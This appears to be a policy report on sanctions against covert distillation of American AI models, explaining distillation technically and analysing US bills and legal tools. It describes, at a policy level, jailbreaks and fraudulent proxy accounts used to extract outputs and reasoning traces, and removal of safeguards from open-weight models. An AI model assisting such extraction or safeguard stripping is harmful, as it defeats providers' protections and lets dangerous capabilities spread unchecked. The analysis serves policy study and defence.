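# Sanctions against covert distillation of American AI models: proof, scope and targeting

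## What distillation is and why sanctions were proposed

Distillation is training one AI model on the outputs or judgements of another. Engineers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the model in training the student. The technique is more than ten years old and AI companies in many countries use it, but it has also become a subject of dispute between governments. American companies sell access to their strongest models but keep the models themselves private. Their terms of service, which every customer accepts, usually forbid using the answers to build a competing model. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale, through channels that hid who was asking. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale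 Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu.

Members of Congress want to respond with sanctions and are considering two measures, blocking sanctions and the Entity List. Blocking sanctions freeze a company's property under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from dealing with the company. Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to foreign parties on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Whether either measure fits the offence depends a good deal on what the student model does and doesn't acquire from the teacher model.

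### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes text one word at a time. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.) At each step it computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Ordinary training uses real text and rewards the model according to the probability it gave the word that actually came next. It treats all other words as equally wrong.

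Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that this wastes information. A trained model gives wrong answers very small probabilities, but one may be a thousand times likelier than another, and those ratios hold much of what the model has learned. So they trained the student to match all the teacher's probabilities.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the coffee into the", and suppose the teacher knows only three words.

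| Next word | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| mug | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| river | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The third column is what the teacher would normally produce. Trained networks tend to give such "peaky" distributions, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains, and a student learns little from numbers so close to zero. The remedy is a temperature, T, which divides every score before the softmax:

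pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of word i and pᵢ its probability. At T = 3 the order of the words stays the same, but the student can now see plainly that "mug" is a near miss and "river" is not. The student then trains to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = (1 − α) · T² · H(p, q) + α · H(y, q′)

In the first term, p is the teacher's softened distribution and q is the student's, at the same temperature. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, which for a given teacher is smallest when q equals p. The second term is ordinary training: y puts all the probability on the correct word, and q′ is the student's distribution at T = 1. The number α sets the relative weight of the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the second. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's influence on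 training by a factor of roughly T², and multiplying the term by T² restores it.

An untrained student might give each of the three words a probability of one third. Its cross-entropy with the softened teacher would then be 1.10, and a perfect match would reduce that to 0.83. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each of the student's scores is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, or −0.111 for "cup", +0.030 for "mug" and +0.081 for "river". Training moves each score against its slope, so it raises "cup" and lowers the other two, "river" by nearly three times as much as "mug". Training on the correct answer alone would lower "mug" and "river" equally. The teacher supplies this distinction between the wrong words at every position in the training text.

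The effect can be large. In one experiment Hinton and colleagues trained a big network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test. A smaller network made 146. When the same small network also had to match the big one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the examples the student saw. After they corrected a single parameter, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though it had met the digit only as a small probability that the teacher attached to other digits. (They chose the correction to suit the test, which flatters the figure a little.)

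### What a customer can do through an API

Google's researchers could see the probabilities they needed to match because Google owned both models, but the customer of a closed model usually cannot. A closed model runs on its owner's machines, and customers reach it through an API, the interface through which software sends prompts to a model and receives its answers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill of April 2026, defines a closed model largely by what the owner withholds. The owner does not share the weights (the numbers that training has fixed inside the model) or other technical information needed to rebuild it, and does not let outsiders host or modify the model themselves. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) adds that ordinary access does not reveal word-by-word probabilities or full private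 reasoning either.

That leaves the distiller with only text to train on. The simplest method is to collect prompts and answers in bulk and train the student to reproduce the answers. At each position, the student now gets one word, whereas Google's student got a whole probability distribution. The distiller could estimate that distribution by asking the same question repeatedly. If asked a thousand times for the next word in the coffee sentence, the teacher would write "cup" about 950 times, "mug" 47 times and "river" twice. But the provider charges for every answer, and the distiller would normally do better to spend the money on a thousand different questions. Either way, the method needs a great many queries.

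An answer alone can teach a student model very little, since the solution to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number. Recent models, however, write out intermediate text before they answer, and this reasoning trace shows how to break the problem up, which approach failed and what to check. A student that trains on traces learns to produce the steps as well as the result, so providers often hide the traces. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained hidden traces. Two months later the NSA, CISA and the FBI listed the extraction of "chain-of-thought" reasoning, another name for the trace, among the Chinese companies' advanced tactics. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that in October, to make traces harder to extract, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, stopped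 users from altering earlier parts of a conversation. The change suggests that some people had tried to extract traces, though it doesn't show how many succeeded.

A third method is reinforcement learning, in which a stronger model can serve as the grader. The student writes several answers to the same question, the grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Sokhansanj counts this as distillation in the current, broader sense of the word, and the label is fair because the teacher's scores improve the student. But the method hardly resembles copying, since the student trains only on text it wrote itself and the teacher may return only a number.

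None of these methods yields a copy of the teacher. The student has its own architecture and weights, and it usually starts from general training that its developer has already paid for. It learns from the teacher only on the topics the distiller asks about, so it can match the teacher on a million programming questions and still differ on tax law. Some political language obscures this. The House bill's statement of purpose describes rivals acquiring "model weights, model architectures" through extraction, but training on outputs delivers neither. Sokhansanj objects to the word "theft" on similar grounds, arguing that the distiller never gets inside the system and most clearly breaks the law in the tricks used to get access.

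### An ordinary technique

Companies distil their own models to make them cheaper to run. In an early example from Google's speech recognition, Hinton and colleagues trained ten versions of an acoustic model, the part that turns sound into speech units, using a slightly outdated design from Android's voice search. Together, the ten classified 61.1% of short slices of sound correctly, against 58.9% for the standard single model. Few companies would run ten models for every voice search, but a single model of the usual size, distilled from the ten, reached 60.8%, keeping more than 80% of the gain.

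Companies also distil one another's models. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and said that AI companies generally do this to each other. Sokhansanj also cites Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, on how much distillation helps people who train small models and release them for anyone to use.

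The two sides agree more about distillation itself than their rhetoric suggests. The three American agencies call it legitimate and useful in research. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called it a neutral technique that developers use around the world, including in the United States, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The spokesperson also accused Washington of a double standard. American officials reply that they object only to distillation of closed models by companies that hide who they are or evade the owners' limits.

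The White House drew that contrast in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent it to the heads of executive departments and agencies on 23 April 2026. He wrote that legitimate distillation into smaller models is a "vital part" of a competitive AI industry. Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that he repeated the point in July, in a statement that also called covert distillation on an industrial scale unacceptable.

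The rest of NSTM-4 concerns covert distillation. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly based in China, were using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) to extract capabilities from American systems. Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) quotes his statement that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". They do, he wrote, let foreign companies sell products that look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. He added that such campaigns can strip out security protocols and mechanisms meant to keep a model ideologically neutral and truthful.

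Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) sets out four commitments the government made in the memorandum. The government would tell American AI companies what it knows about the tactics and the actors, help the companies coordinate their defences, and work with them on best practices for spotting and stopping large campaigns. The fourth commitment, to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, is the one that matters for sanctions, but it is also the vaguest. Kratsios named no company in the memorandum and announced no penalty.

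### From DeepSeek R1 to December 2026

The dispute began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with American systems at what looked like a fraction of the cost. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In February 2026 OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to lawmakers, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of harvesting Claude's answers through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the House bill on April 15, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it with bipartisan support on April 22, and Kratsios issued NSTM-4 the next day. On April 24 the State Department reportedly told American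 diplomats to warn their foreign counterparts about three of the Chinese companies (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). China's foreign ministry called the American claims groundless.

On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot AI by name of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new model, Kimi K3, and by late summer there was talk of putting Chinese developers on the Entity List. On 5 August four senators, two from each party, introduced a companion to the House bill. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) would make sanctions mandatory unless the President waived them. The joint advisory followed in September, and on the 9th the Chinese commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted on it. CTB with Zhou Zhou found that by mid-October the Commerce Department had listed nobody over distillation.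 On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was still recommending that the government "impose costs" on illicit extraction. As far as the public record shows, sanctions for distillation were still only a proposal at the start of December 2026, although Z.AI was already on the Entity List for other reasons. The government had meanwhile tightened its chip controls with a Commerce Department rule, in effect since 19 November, that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China.

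### The reasons for acting

The simplest complaint is that the company that trains a leading model bears the cost of the research and computing, while a distiller gets part of the result for the price of the queries. Anthropic says that competitors can acquire capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and cost. The three agencies make the same charge against DeepSeek, and they call its widely quoted training bill of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. A sponsor of a later bill, which would have the government write guidance on distillation attacks, told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation attacks reward stealing over innovation.

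Critics answer that the American companies built their own models on other people's writing, mostly without asking or paying, and several lawsuits allege the same. Sokhansanj adds that those companies also drew on open-source software and published research. This is a good reply to a moral complaint about distillation, but a weaker one to a government that simply wants its own industry to stay ahead, since a government can protect an industry even if that industry has also behaved badly. Still, free-riding is a commercial grievance. The drafters of both bills seem to see this as a weakness in the case for sanctions, because they put the threat to national security and foreign policy first, and intellectual property and competitiveness after it.

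The argument about chips is more closely tied to security. The United States restricts exports of advanced processors so that Chinese developers have less computing power. Distillation partly gets around this restriction. The American company uses its computing power to make a strong teacher model, and the student's developer gets the benefit as text, which does not go through customs. According to the three agencies, DeepSeek distilled American models to cut its computing and research costs. Chinese companies have stayed competitive despite the controls by developing models at much lower cost, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes that advantage as now in danger.

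It is plausible that distillation weakens the chip controls, but not that it defeats them, because training the student model still requires chips. Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power altogether, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Kratsios's accusation in July covered both the distillation of Fable and the use of advanced American servers, either newly acquired or reached through Thailand. A company that could get everything it needed from an API would have little reason to use those servers.

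Officials also worry about safeguards. American developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack. A student model may not learn to refuse them, because the distiller chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. According to the House committees' report, an American developer found in September 2026 that Z.AI's newest model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Z.AI publishes its model's weights, and the committees say that anyone can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

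That is alarming, but the danger comes mostly from open weights, since anyone with modest funds can do the same to an open-weight model trained without a teacher. Distillation adds to the danger only if it gave the model a dangerous ability that it would otherwise have lacked or gained later. Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, find out whether it does, and would hold off on stronger measures until then.

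The most serious reason is military. China's policy of military-civil fusion removes barriers between its commercial companies and its armed forces. The commentary in Just Security describes a "distillation cascade" in which capabilities pass from American models to a few Chinese companies, then to other companies, and finally to military and intelligence systems, without the original safety constraints. Huizenga, the House bill's sponsor, stresses the cyber capabilities of American models.

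If a Chinese company supplies the army, the government can act against it on that ground without proving distillation. It nearly did so in 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The case against DeepSeek concerned its contribution to China's military and intelligence services, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). The administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, not because it lacked proof. The military argument therefore gives a reason to sanction some of the accused companies, but distillation is a small part of that argument.

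An article in Just Security argues for sanctions on the grounds that technical safeguards do not change developers' incentives. Chinese developers gain a great deal from distillation campaigns and lose very little when a provider closes an account, and only the government can impose a penalty large enough to change that. Covert distillation is also hard to detect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research group in Washington, compared finding it among legitimate requests to looking for needles in an enormous haystack. Sokhansanj doubts that sanctions would work better than safeguards, and thinks they may be more useful as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation. There is some recent evidence that safeguards work. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and an anonymous source in The Business Times attributed this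 partly to American companies' more effective safeguards against distillation. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but the account suggests that private defences can hinder distillers without help from the Treasury.

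## Where ordinary distillation ends and covert distillation begins

American officials object to distillation when the distiller acts covertly or evades a provider's limits. The two bills in Congress would go further by punishing a "model extraction attack", which a person can commit openly, under their own name and with a paid account.

### What the bills forbid

The U.S. House of Representatives and U.S. Senate bills define the attack in almost the same words. Someone extracts the capabilities of a closed model without authorisation, and does so to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another AI model. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

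- The distiller gets round the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- The distiller uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- The distiller breaks a term of service that specifically forbids using the model's outputs or interactions to build or improve another model.

Evasion and false credentials make distillation covert. A breach of contract involves neither, but it is enough by itself because the list joins its items with "or".

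Under both bills as written, a doctoral student in Utrecht would carry out a model extraction attack if she collected two hundred answers from an American model and trained a small Dutch-language model on them, against the provider's terms. This would be true even if she opened the account in her own name, paid with her own card and deceived nobody. The provider would not notice the cost, and her model would not threaten anyone's security.

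Neither definition sets a minimum number of queries or requires any damage. The Senate bill's title refers to "Large-scale" distillation, but two hundred answers would satisfy its definition. Both bills also target the "fraudulent account network provider", a foreign seller of accounts that let people get round location limits, but only if the seller acts "knowingly and intentionally". The definition of the attack does not include those words. Officials would have to show that the student meant to build a model, but not that she knew about the term she broke or meant to break it.

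The word "specifically" narrows the contract condition, so a customer who breaks a rule against spam does not meet it. Many no-training terms are also narrower than the bills. Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that providers generally forbid customers to build *competing* language-model products. A free Dutch model may not compete with anything the provider sells, in which case the student has kept to the terms, but she would have to guess what the provider means by "competing".

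Other parts of the definition are unclear. The access controls that a distiller must not circumvent include "contractual" ones, which could be read to make any breach of contract a circumvention. That would be a poor reading, because the drafters gave breach its own condition and limited it to specific bans, and the limit would be pointless if every breach already counted. The bills do not define "capabilities", and their only examples are things that distillation does not deliver, such as weights. A lawyer for an accused company could therefore argue that the client extracted nothing the bill protects, but that argument would probably fail, because the rest of the definition is plainly about queries and outputs.

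The word "develop" causes more trouble because it also covers uses that aren't distillation. Many AI developers now have models write much of their code. If a French company asks a closed American model to write its training software, the company is using the outputs to develop another model, but it isn't distilling anything. It is unclear whether the company has "extracted capabilities".

### Inferring the purpose

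A distiller rarely tells the provider what the answers are for, so both bills let officials infer the purpose from all the circumstances. As examples, they list the volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development timeline.

These signs can be strong evidence together. If three thousand accounts send similar programming questions day and night for six weeks, and all stop shortly before a company releases a coding model, it is hard to think of an ordinary customer who behaves like that. Each sign is much weaker alone. A software firm with three thousand engineers also sends many programming queries. The match with a timeline is weaker still, because a company that releases a model every few months is always developing one, so its queries will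 match some timeline whatever their purpose.

Safety researchers risk being mistaken for attackers. Someone testing whether a model will help with cyberattacks may send a huge number of prompts about that one dangerous capability, and may spread them over several accounts so that the provider does not recognise the test. If the tester's employer also builds models, all the listed signs are present. The tester trains nothing and so commits no attack, but an official who looked only at the traffic could easily think otherwise. Officials could also weigh evidence of innocence, such as a published test plan, but the bills do not mention any.

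The inference covers purpose only. It does not help to establish who sent the queries.

### A private contract decides

Both bills exclude training that complies with the owner's terms, falls within a permitted exception or has the owner's express authorisation. Their statements of purpose call such training a "legitimate research method". The exclusion protects researchers whose provider permits their work, but the bills contain no exception of their own for research, teaching or safety testing.

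The owner of the model therefore decides, by contract, which conduct the government may sanction. The same experiment can be lawful with one company's model and an attack on another's, and a company can make future experiments count as attacks by changing its published terms. A Chinese developer that bought a distillation licence would commit no extraction attack, even if the student model ended up in a military system. If the bills are meant to protect national security, it is strange that a private company's consent should determine whether the government can impose sanctions.

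*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) supports the House bill in general but objects to its reliance on terms of service. These are private contracts, it argues, which vary between providers, change often and forbid much that poses little or no security risk. It proposes defining the offence as account fraud combined with systematic extraction. The Institute for Law & AI similarly argues that if every breach of the terms counts as theft, the concept of theft has "no limiting principle".

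The drafters' choice has some merit. The owner's permission settles many ordinary disputes, including whether a person walking across a field is a guest or a trespasser. Terms of service are also public, and a vague ban on "improper" distillation would give researchers less warning. But under the bills, breaking those terms could lead to sanctions, and governments do not usually freeze people's assets for trespassing. Providers also have not treated their ban on building competing models as very important. Lambert reports in his Interconnects essay that they have largely left it unenforced, and that he knows of only one prominent case, before the recent Chinese ones, in which a provider restricted a company's accounts. He thinks it very likely that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree.

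Few of these people would ever face sanctions. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) bases its cost estimate on the expectation that the House bill would affect "very few additional people and entities". That is probably right, since nobody expects the Treasury to pursue a student in Utrecht. The estimate describes the offence as illicit access to a model's technical characteristics, which is narrower than what the bill itself covers. If the number stays small, it will be because officials choose a few targets from the many people who technically qualify. A good definition would reduce the number who qualify.

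### Whom the bills cover

To be sanctioned, an attacker must also be an "entity of concern" in the House bill or a "person of concern" in the Senate bill. Only a foreign person can qualify. One qualifies by being located or headquartered in a country of concern, having an ultimate parent company there, or acting under the direction or control of such a company. Conducting or attempting a model extraction attack on a closed model with an American owner also qualifies a foreign person.

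Countries of concern are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, and any other country under an American arms embargo that the government adds to the list. But the list does little to limit who can face sanctions for distillation, because any foreigner who attempts an attack is a person of concern, wherever they live, and that includes the student once she starts collecting answers.

The contract condition matters more in friendly countries than in China, even though the bills' official titles refer to "foreign adversaries". OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so a Chinese developer that distils their models will usually have evaded a geographic restriction before it breaks any no-training term, and the breach adds little to the case against it. In the Netherlands or Japan, where anyone can open an account, the breach may be the whole case.

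The bills may also miss some people the drafters surely wanted to catch. For example, a reseller in Singapore with no Chinese owner or controller might sell accounts to Chinese developers but extract nothing itself. It would fit the description of a fraudulent account network provider, but both bills apply blocking sanctions only to persons or entities of concern, and it is not clear that the reseller is one. The government could argue that selling the accounts is part of conducting the attack.

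Both bills exclude any "United States person", but only the Senate bill defines the term. It covers any citizen or permanent resident, any company organised under American law, and any person located in the United States. Under that definition, an American subsidiary of Alibaba is not a foreign person, and a Chinese engineer who distils Claude from San Francisco is a United States person while in the country. The engineer's employer in Beijing remains a person of concern.

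| Point of difference | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| What must evade controls, use false credentials or break the terms | "such querying" | "such extraction" |
| Whose terms count | The owner's or an authorised provider's | The owner's only |
| "United States person" | No definition | Includes anyone located in the United States |

The difference in the middle row concerns companies that resell access to someone else's model, as large cloud providers do. If the reseller bans training on outputs but the owner doesn't, a customer who trains on them can meet the House bill's contract condition but not the Senate bill's.

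The House Foreign Affairs Committee did not change the House bill's definition of the attack. Its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists only one amendment, by the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, which members adopted by voice before approving the bill by 43 votes to none. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026) transfers duties from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In June Huizenga offered the text again as an addition to a defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The definition was identical, including a misprint about accounts used "in a coordinated matter", which the senators later corrected.

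### Ten cases

The table applies the definition to ten cases, some real and some invented. The teacher has an American owner unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Covert distillation? | Model extraction attack? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company trains a model on answers from thousands of false accounts | Yes | Yes, probably on every condition |
| Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University use about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model for a paper | Depends on how they got access | Yes, if they trained a model against the terms |
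| A European university trains a small model under its own name, against the terms | No | Yes, for the breach alone |
| xAI, an American company, distils OpenAI's models | Musk's testimony does not settle it | Possibly, but no sanction could follow |
| A developer trains on a closed model's answers found on the web | No | Probably not |
| A developer buys answers from a reseller that used false accounts | Yes, at least by the reseller | Doubtful for the buyer under the House bill, likelier under the Senate bill |
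| A developer trains on the outputs of an open-weight model | No | No |
| A developer uses a closed model only to grade the student's answers | Only if the developer hides or evades limits | Yes, if the terms forbid it |
| A closed model helps to train a document reader, which prepares data for a chatbot | Only if the developer hides or evades limits | Perhaps for the reader, unclear for the chatbot |
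| A safety tester sends a million prompts and trains nothing | No | No, but officials might infer one |

Any sensible definition of covert distillation would include the company with thousands of false accounts, which is the case officials describe. The Shanghai paper is harder to classify. Its five thousand answers are few compared with the campaigns Anthropic has described, and the researchers published their work, though they may still have hidden it from OpenAI. An account opened from Shanghai would probably have evaded OpenAI's geographic restrictions, while a colleague abroad might have had proper access. This matters less under the bills, because they treat training against the terms as an attack either way.

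Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. If OpenAI's terms specifically forbade this, xAI may well have carried out a model extraction attack, since the definition of such an attack does not mention the attacker's nationality. But xAI is American, so it cannot be an entity of concern, whereas a Canadian company that did the same could be.

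Nearly every developer has some chatbot answers in its training data, because people post them on forums, in code repositories and in articles, and any recent collection of web text contains some. A developer who trains on these answers has not queried the closed model, used false credentials or agreed to its terms. The House bill requires "querying", so it almost certainly does not cover this developer. The Senate bill requires only "extraction", which might include the training itself, but a developer who found the text in public has still met none of the conditions.

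The same difference in wording matters more when the developer buys the answers. Chinese developers often work through a proxy network, a reseller's pool of accounts that hides the real customer. If a developer orders a million answers on chosen topics and the reseller collects them through false accounts, it seems fair to treat the reseller as the developer's agent and the querying as the developer's own. If the reseller already has the answers, the developer hasn't queried the model, and the House bill may not apply. Under the Senate bill, the government could argue that the purchase completes an extraction that began with false credentials. The Senate wording is better for catching customers of proxy networks, but it could also catch an innocent buyer, because the definition doesn't require the buyer to know how the answers were obtained.

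Open-weight models are the easiest case because the bills protect only closed ones. Lambert writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. That is ordinary distillation. Some of those Chinese models may themselves have learned from American closed models, in which case Nemotron indirectly learned a little from the closed models too, but still without querying them.

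The definition covers more than copying. Suppose a developer uses one model to grade the answers of another, the student, and uses the grades to improve it. The grades are outputs, and the contract condition also covers "interactions". If the terms forbid this use, the grading is an attack, even though the student trains only on its own text.

Lambert gives the example of a developer who uses a GPT model to produce initial training data for a small specialised model, such as olmOCR, which turns PDFs into clean text. The small model then converts many documents, and the developer trains a new model on the results. Lambert asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT. Technically it hardly is, because GPT helped teach the small model to read a page, while the final model learns mostly from what people wrote on those pages. Legally it might still be an attack if the developer planned the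 whole sequence from the start, because what matters under the bills is the purpose of the extraction, and they do not limit the number of steps. A foreign developer might keep to the terms when it trains the small model, which does not compete with any chatbot, and break them when it produces a chatbot.

Safety testing without training seems to fall outside the definition, but the case is less clear when the tester is also a developer. If the developer learns from the tests how a rival's model resists jailbreaks, and then makes its own model resist them too, it has used "interactions" to improve another AI model, even though most people would call this good practice.

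### Attack, theft or abuse

The two sides also disagree about terminology. Huizenga told a Michigan radio station that the conduct is "called model extraction, or distillation", and described it as theft of American intellectual property (WIRX, *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*). His own bill is more careful, and its statement of purpose calls authorised training "fundamentally distinct" from model extraction attacks. Other supporters of action qualify the word "distillation". The White House memorandum uses "adversarial distillation", and IAPS, a policy institute that wants stronger measures, uses "distillation attacks" in *AI Distillation Attacks*.

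Lambert considers "distillation attack" a "horrible term". He writes that some Chinese companies do hack or jailbreak APIs and that it is important to stop them, but he would call this jailbreaking or API abuse, because the offence is the jailbreaking and not the training that follows. He worries that people who know little about the subject, including some lawmakers, will come to associate all distillation with crime. He compares this to how "open source" and "open weight", which meant different things to specialists, both became "open models" to everyone else.

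Lambert is also suspicious of how Anthropic worded its charge. In its account of the Chinese campaigns, the company calls distillation widespread and legitimate, then says that competitors can use it illicitly to gain powerful capabilities quickly and cheaply. Lambert points out that this passage leaves out the jailbreaking, hacking and false identities that illicit use often involves. Without them, the passage describes only a competitor that learned cheaply. The contract condition in the bills has the same weakness.

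The term "attack" is more defensible than Lambert allows. Computer security researchers have long used "extraction attack" for any method of reconstructing a model from its answers, including experiments on their own systems, so in that field the term doesn't imply wrongdoing. It does on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", which both bills would create. "API abuse" describes false accounts and jailbreaks well but leaves out their purpose. Spammers also abuse APIs, but nobody proposes adding them to the Entity List for helping China's AI industry.

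"Theft" is the least accurate of these words, since the distiller never obtains the model. Distillation could still be theft in a looser, legal sense if the distiller took a trade secret or infringed a copyright, but that is doubtful too. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a trade secret claim against distillation, as the AI companies describe it, is very unlikely to succeed under current law. One recent lawsuit treated jailbreaking as misappropriation of a trade secret, but observers found the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before a court reached the merits. On copyright, Karim (2026) asks in *Stealing the mind of a machine* whether distillation can be more than learning if nobody holds a copyright in the outputs. Advocates seem to see the gap, since IAPS wants Congress to amend the House bill to address how distillation attacks relate to trade secret theft.

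### China's objection and the American reply

The Chinese government first answered the accusations directly in July 2026, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation titled *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The spokesperson said that the American charges lacked evidence and legal backing and amounted to a double standard. The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones, that some already lead the world, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training.

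The point about timing is not very strong. A short interval would rule out distillation only if it were too short to collect answers and train on them, and the ministry did not say how long that takes. A developer with a leading model could also have distilled from other models. It can train on one model's programming answers and another's mathematics answers, add its own research, and beat both on some tests. CSET also notes that the ministry flatly rejected the charge of distillation while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. The second claim makes the first harder to believe, though the two do not strictly contradict each other.

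The complaint about evidence is fairer. In September, Chen and Li pointed out that the American agencies' advisory gave no evidence for its allegations. Publishing an accusation does not prove it, even if the NSA helped write it. Whether better evidence exists is a separate question from whether the alleged conduct would be wrong.

On that second matter, the ministry's best argument is that the bills apply a double standard, and their text supports this. They define a model extraction attack as extraction from a model with an American owner, and they allow sanctions only against foreign parties. So neither bill would apply if an American company used false accounts to distil a closed model from Alibaba. The American side can fairly answer that countries write sanctions laws to protect their own interests, and that China is free to write one too. But it cannot then also claim that the bills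 enforce a general rule of fair dealing.

The charge also has American supporters. Klaassen (2026) argues in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that Washington cannot call Chinese companies' training on American outputs a "malicious attack" while treating American companies' training on the world's writing as fair use. Johnson likewise calls the question of who ultimately owns the data in AI systems fraught.

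The American reply is that covert distillation is wrong because of how the distiller gets access. A company that lies about who it is, or gets round a ban on its country, has deceived the seller, whether or not anyone owns the outputs and however the seller trained its own model. This answers most of what the ministry said. Calling distillation a neutral technique is no defence to a charge of fraud, and the ministry's July statement did not discuss false accounts or proxy networks.

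But the reply justifies only the part of the definition that covers evasion and false credentials. It gives no reason for the bills to cover the student in Utrecht, who told the provider exactly who she was.

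## The legal tools and what each requires the government to show

The student in Utrecht faces little risk for now because neither bill is law, but the government could already use several older laws against a Chinese company with thousands of false accounts. None of these laws mentions model extraction attacks. They differ in how much officials must show and whether a judge may review it.

| Tool | Who decides | What the government must show | How the target can contest it |
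|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of several departments | Reasonable cause to believe that the party acts, or may act, against American security or foreign policy | Written request to the same committee; very little court review |
| Blocking sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The President declares an emergency; usually the Treasury names the parties | That the party fits the description in the President's order | Petition to the Treasury; deferential court review |
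| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | The President | Knowing involvement in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets, and a significant threat | Request for removal; deferential court review |
| Chinese military companies list | The Defense Department | Ties to China's military or defence industry, and operations in the United States | Request for removal; ordinary court review |
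| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Prosecutors, then a jury | Unauthorised access, beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal trial |

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a criminal law, not a sanctions law, but it comes closest to describing what covert distillers do wrong.

### The Entity List

The Commerce Department can put a foreign party on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the party has acted, or poses a significant risk of acting, against American national security or foreign policy interests. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls this a relatively low threshold and finds that the record against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax appears to meet it.

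In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court used the phrase "specific and articulable facts" to describe what a police officer needs before stopping and frisking someone. That standard is much lower than the one a prosecutor must meet to convict.

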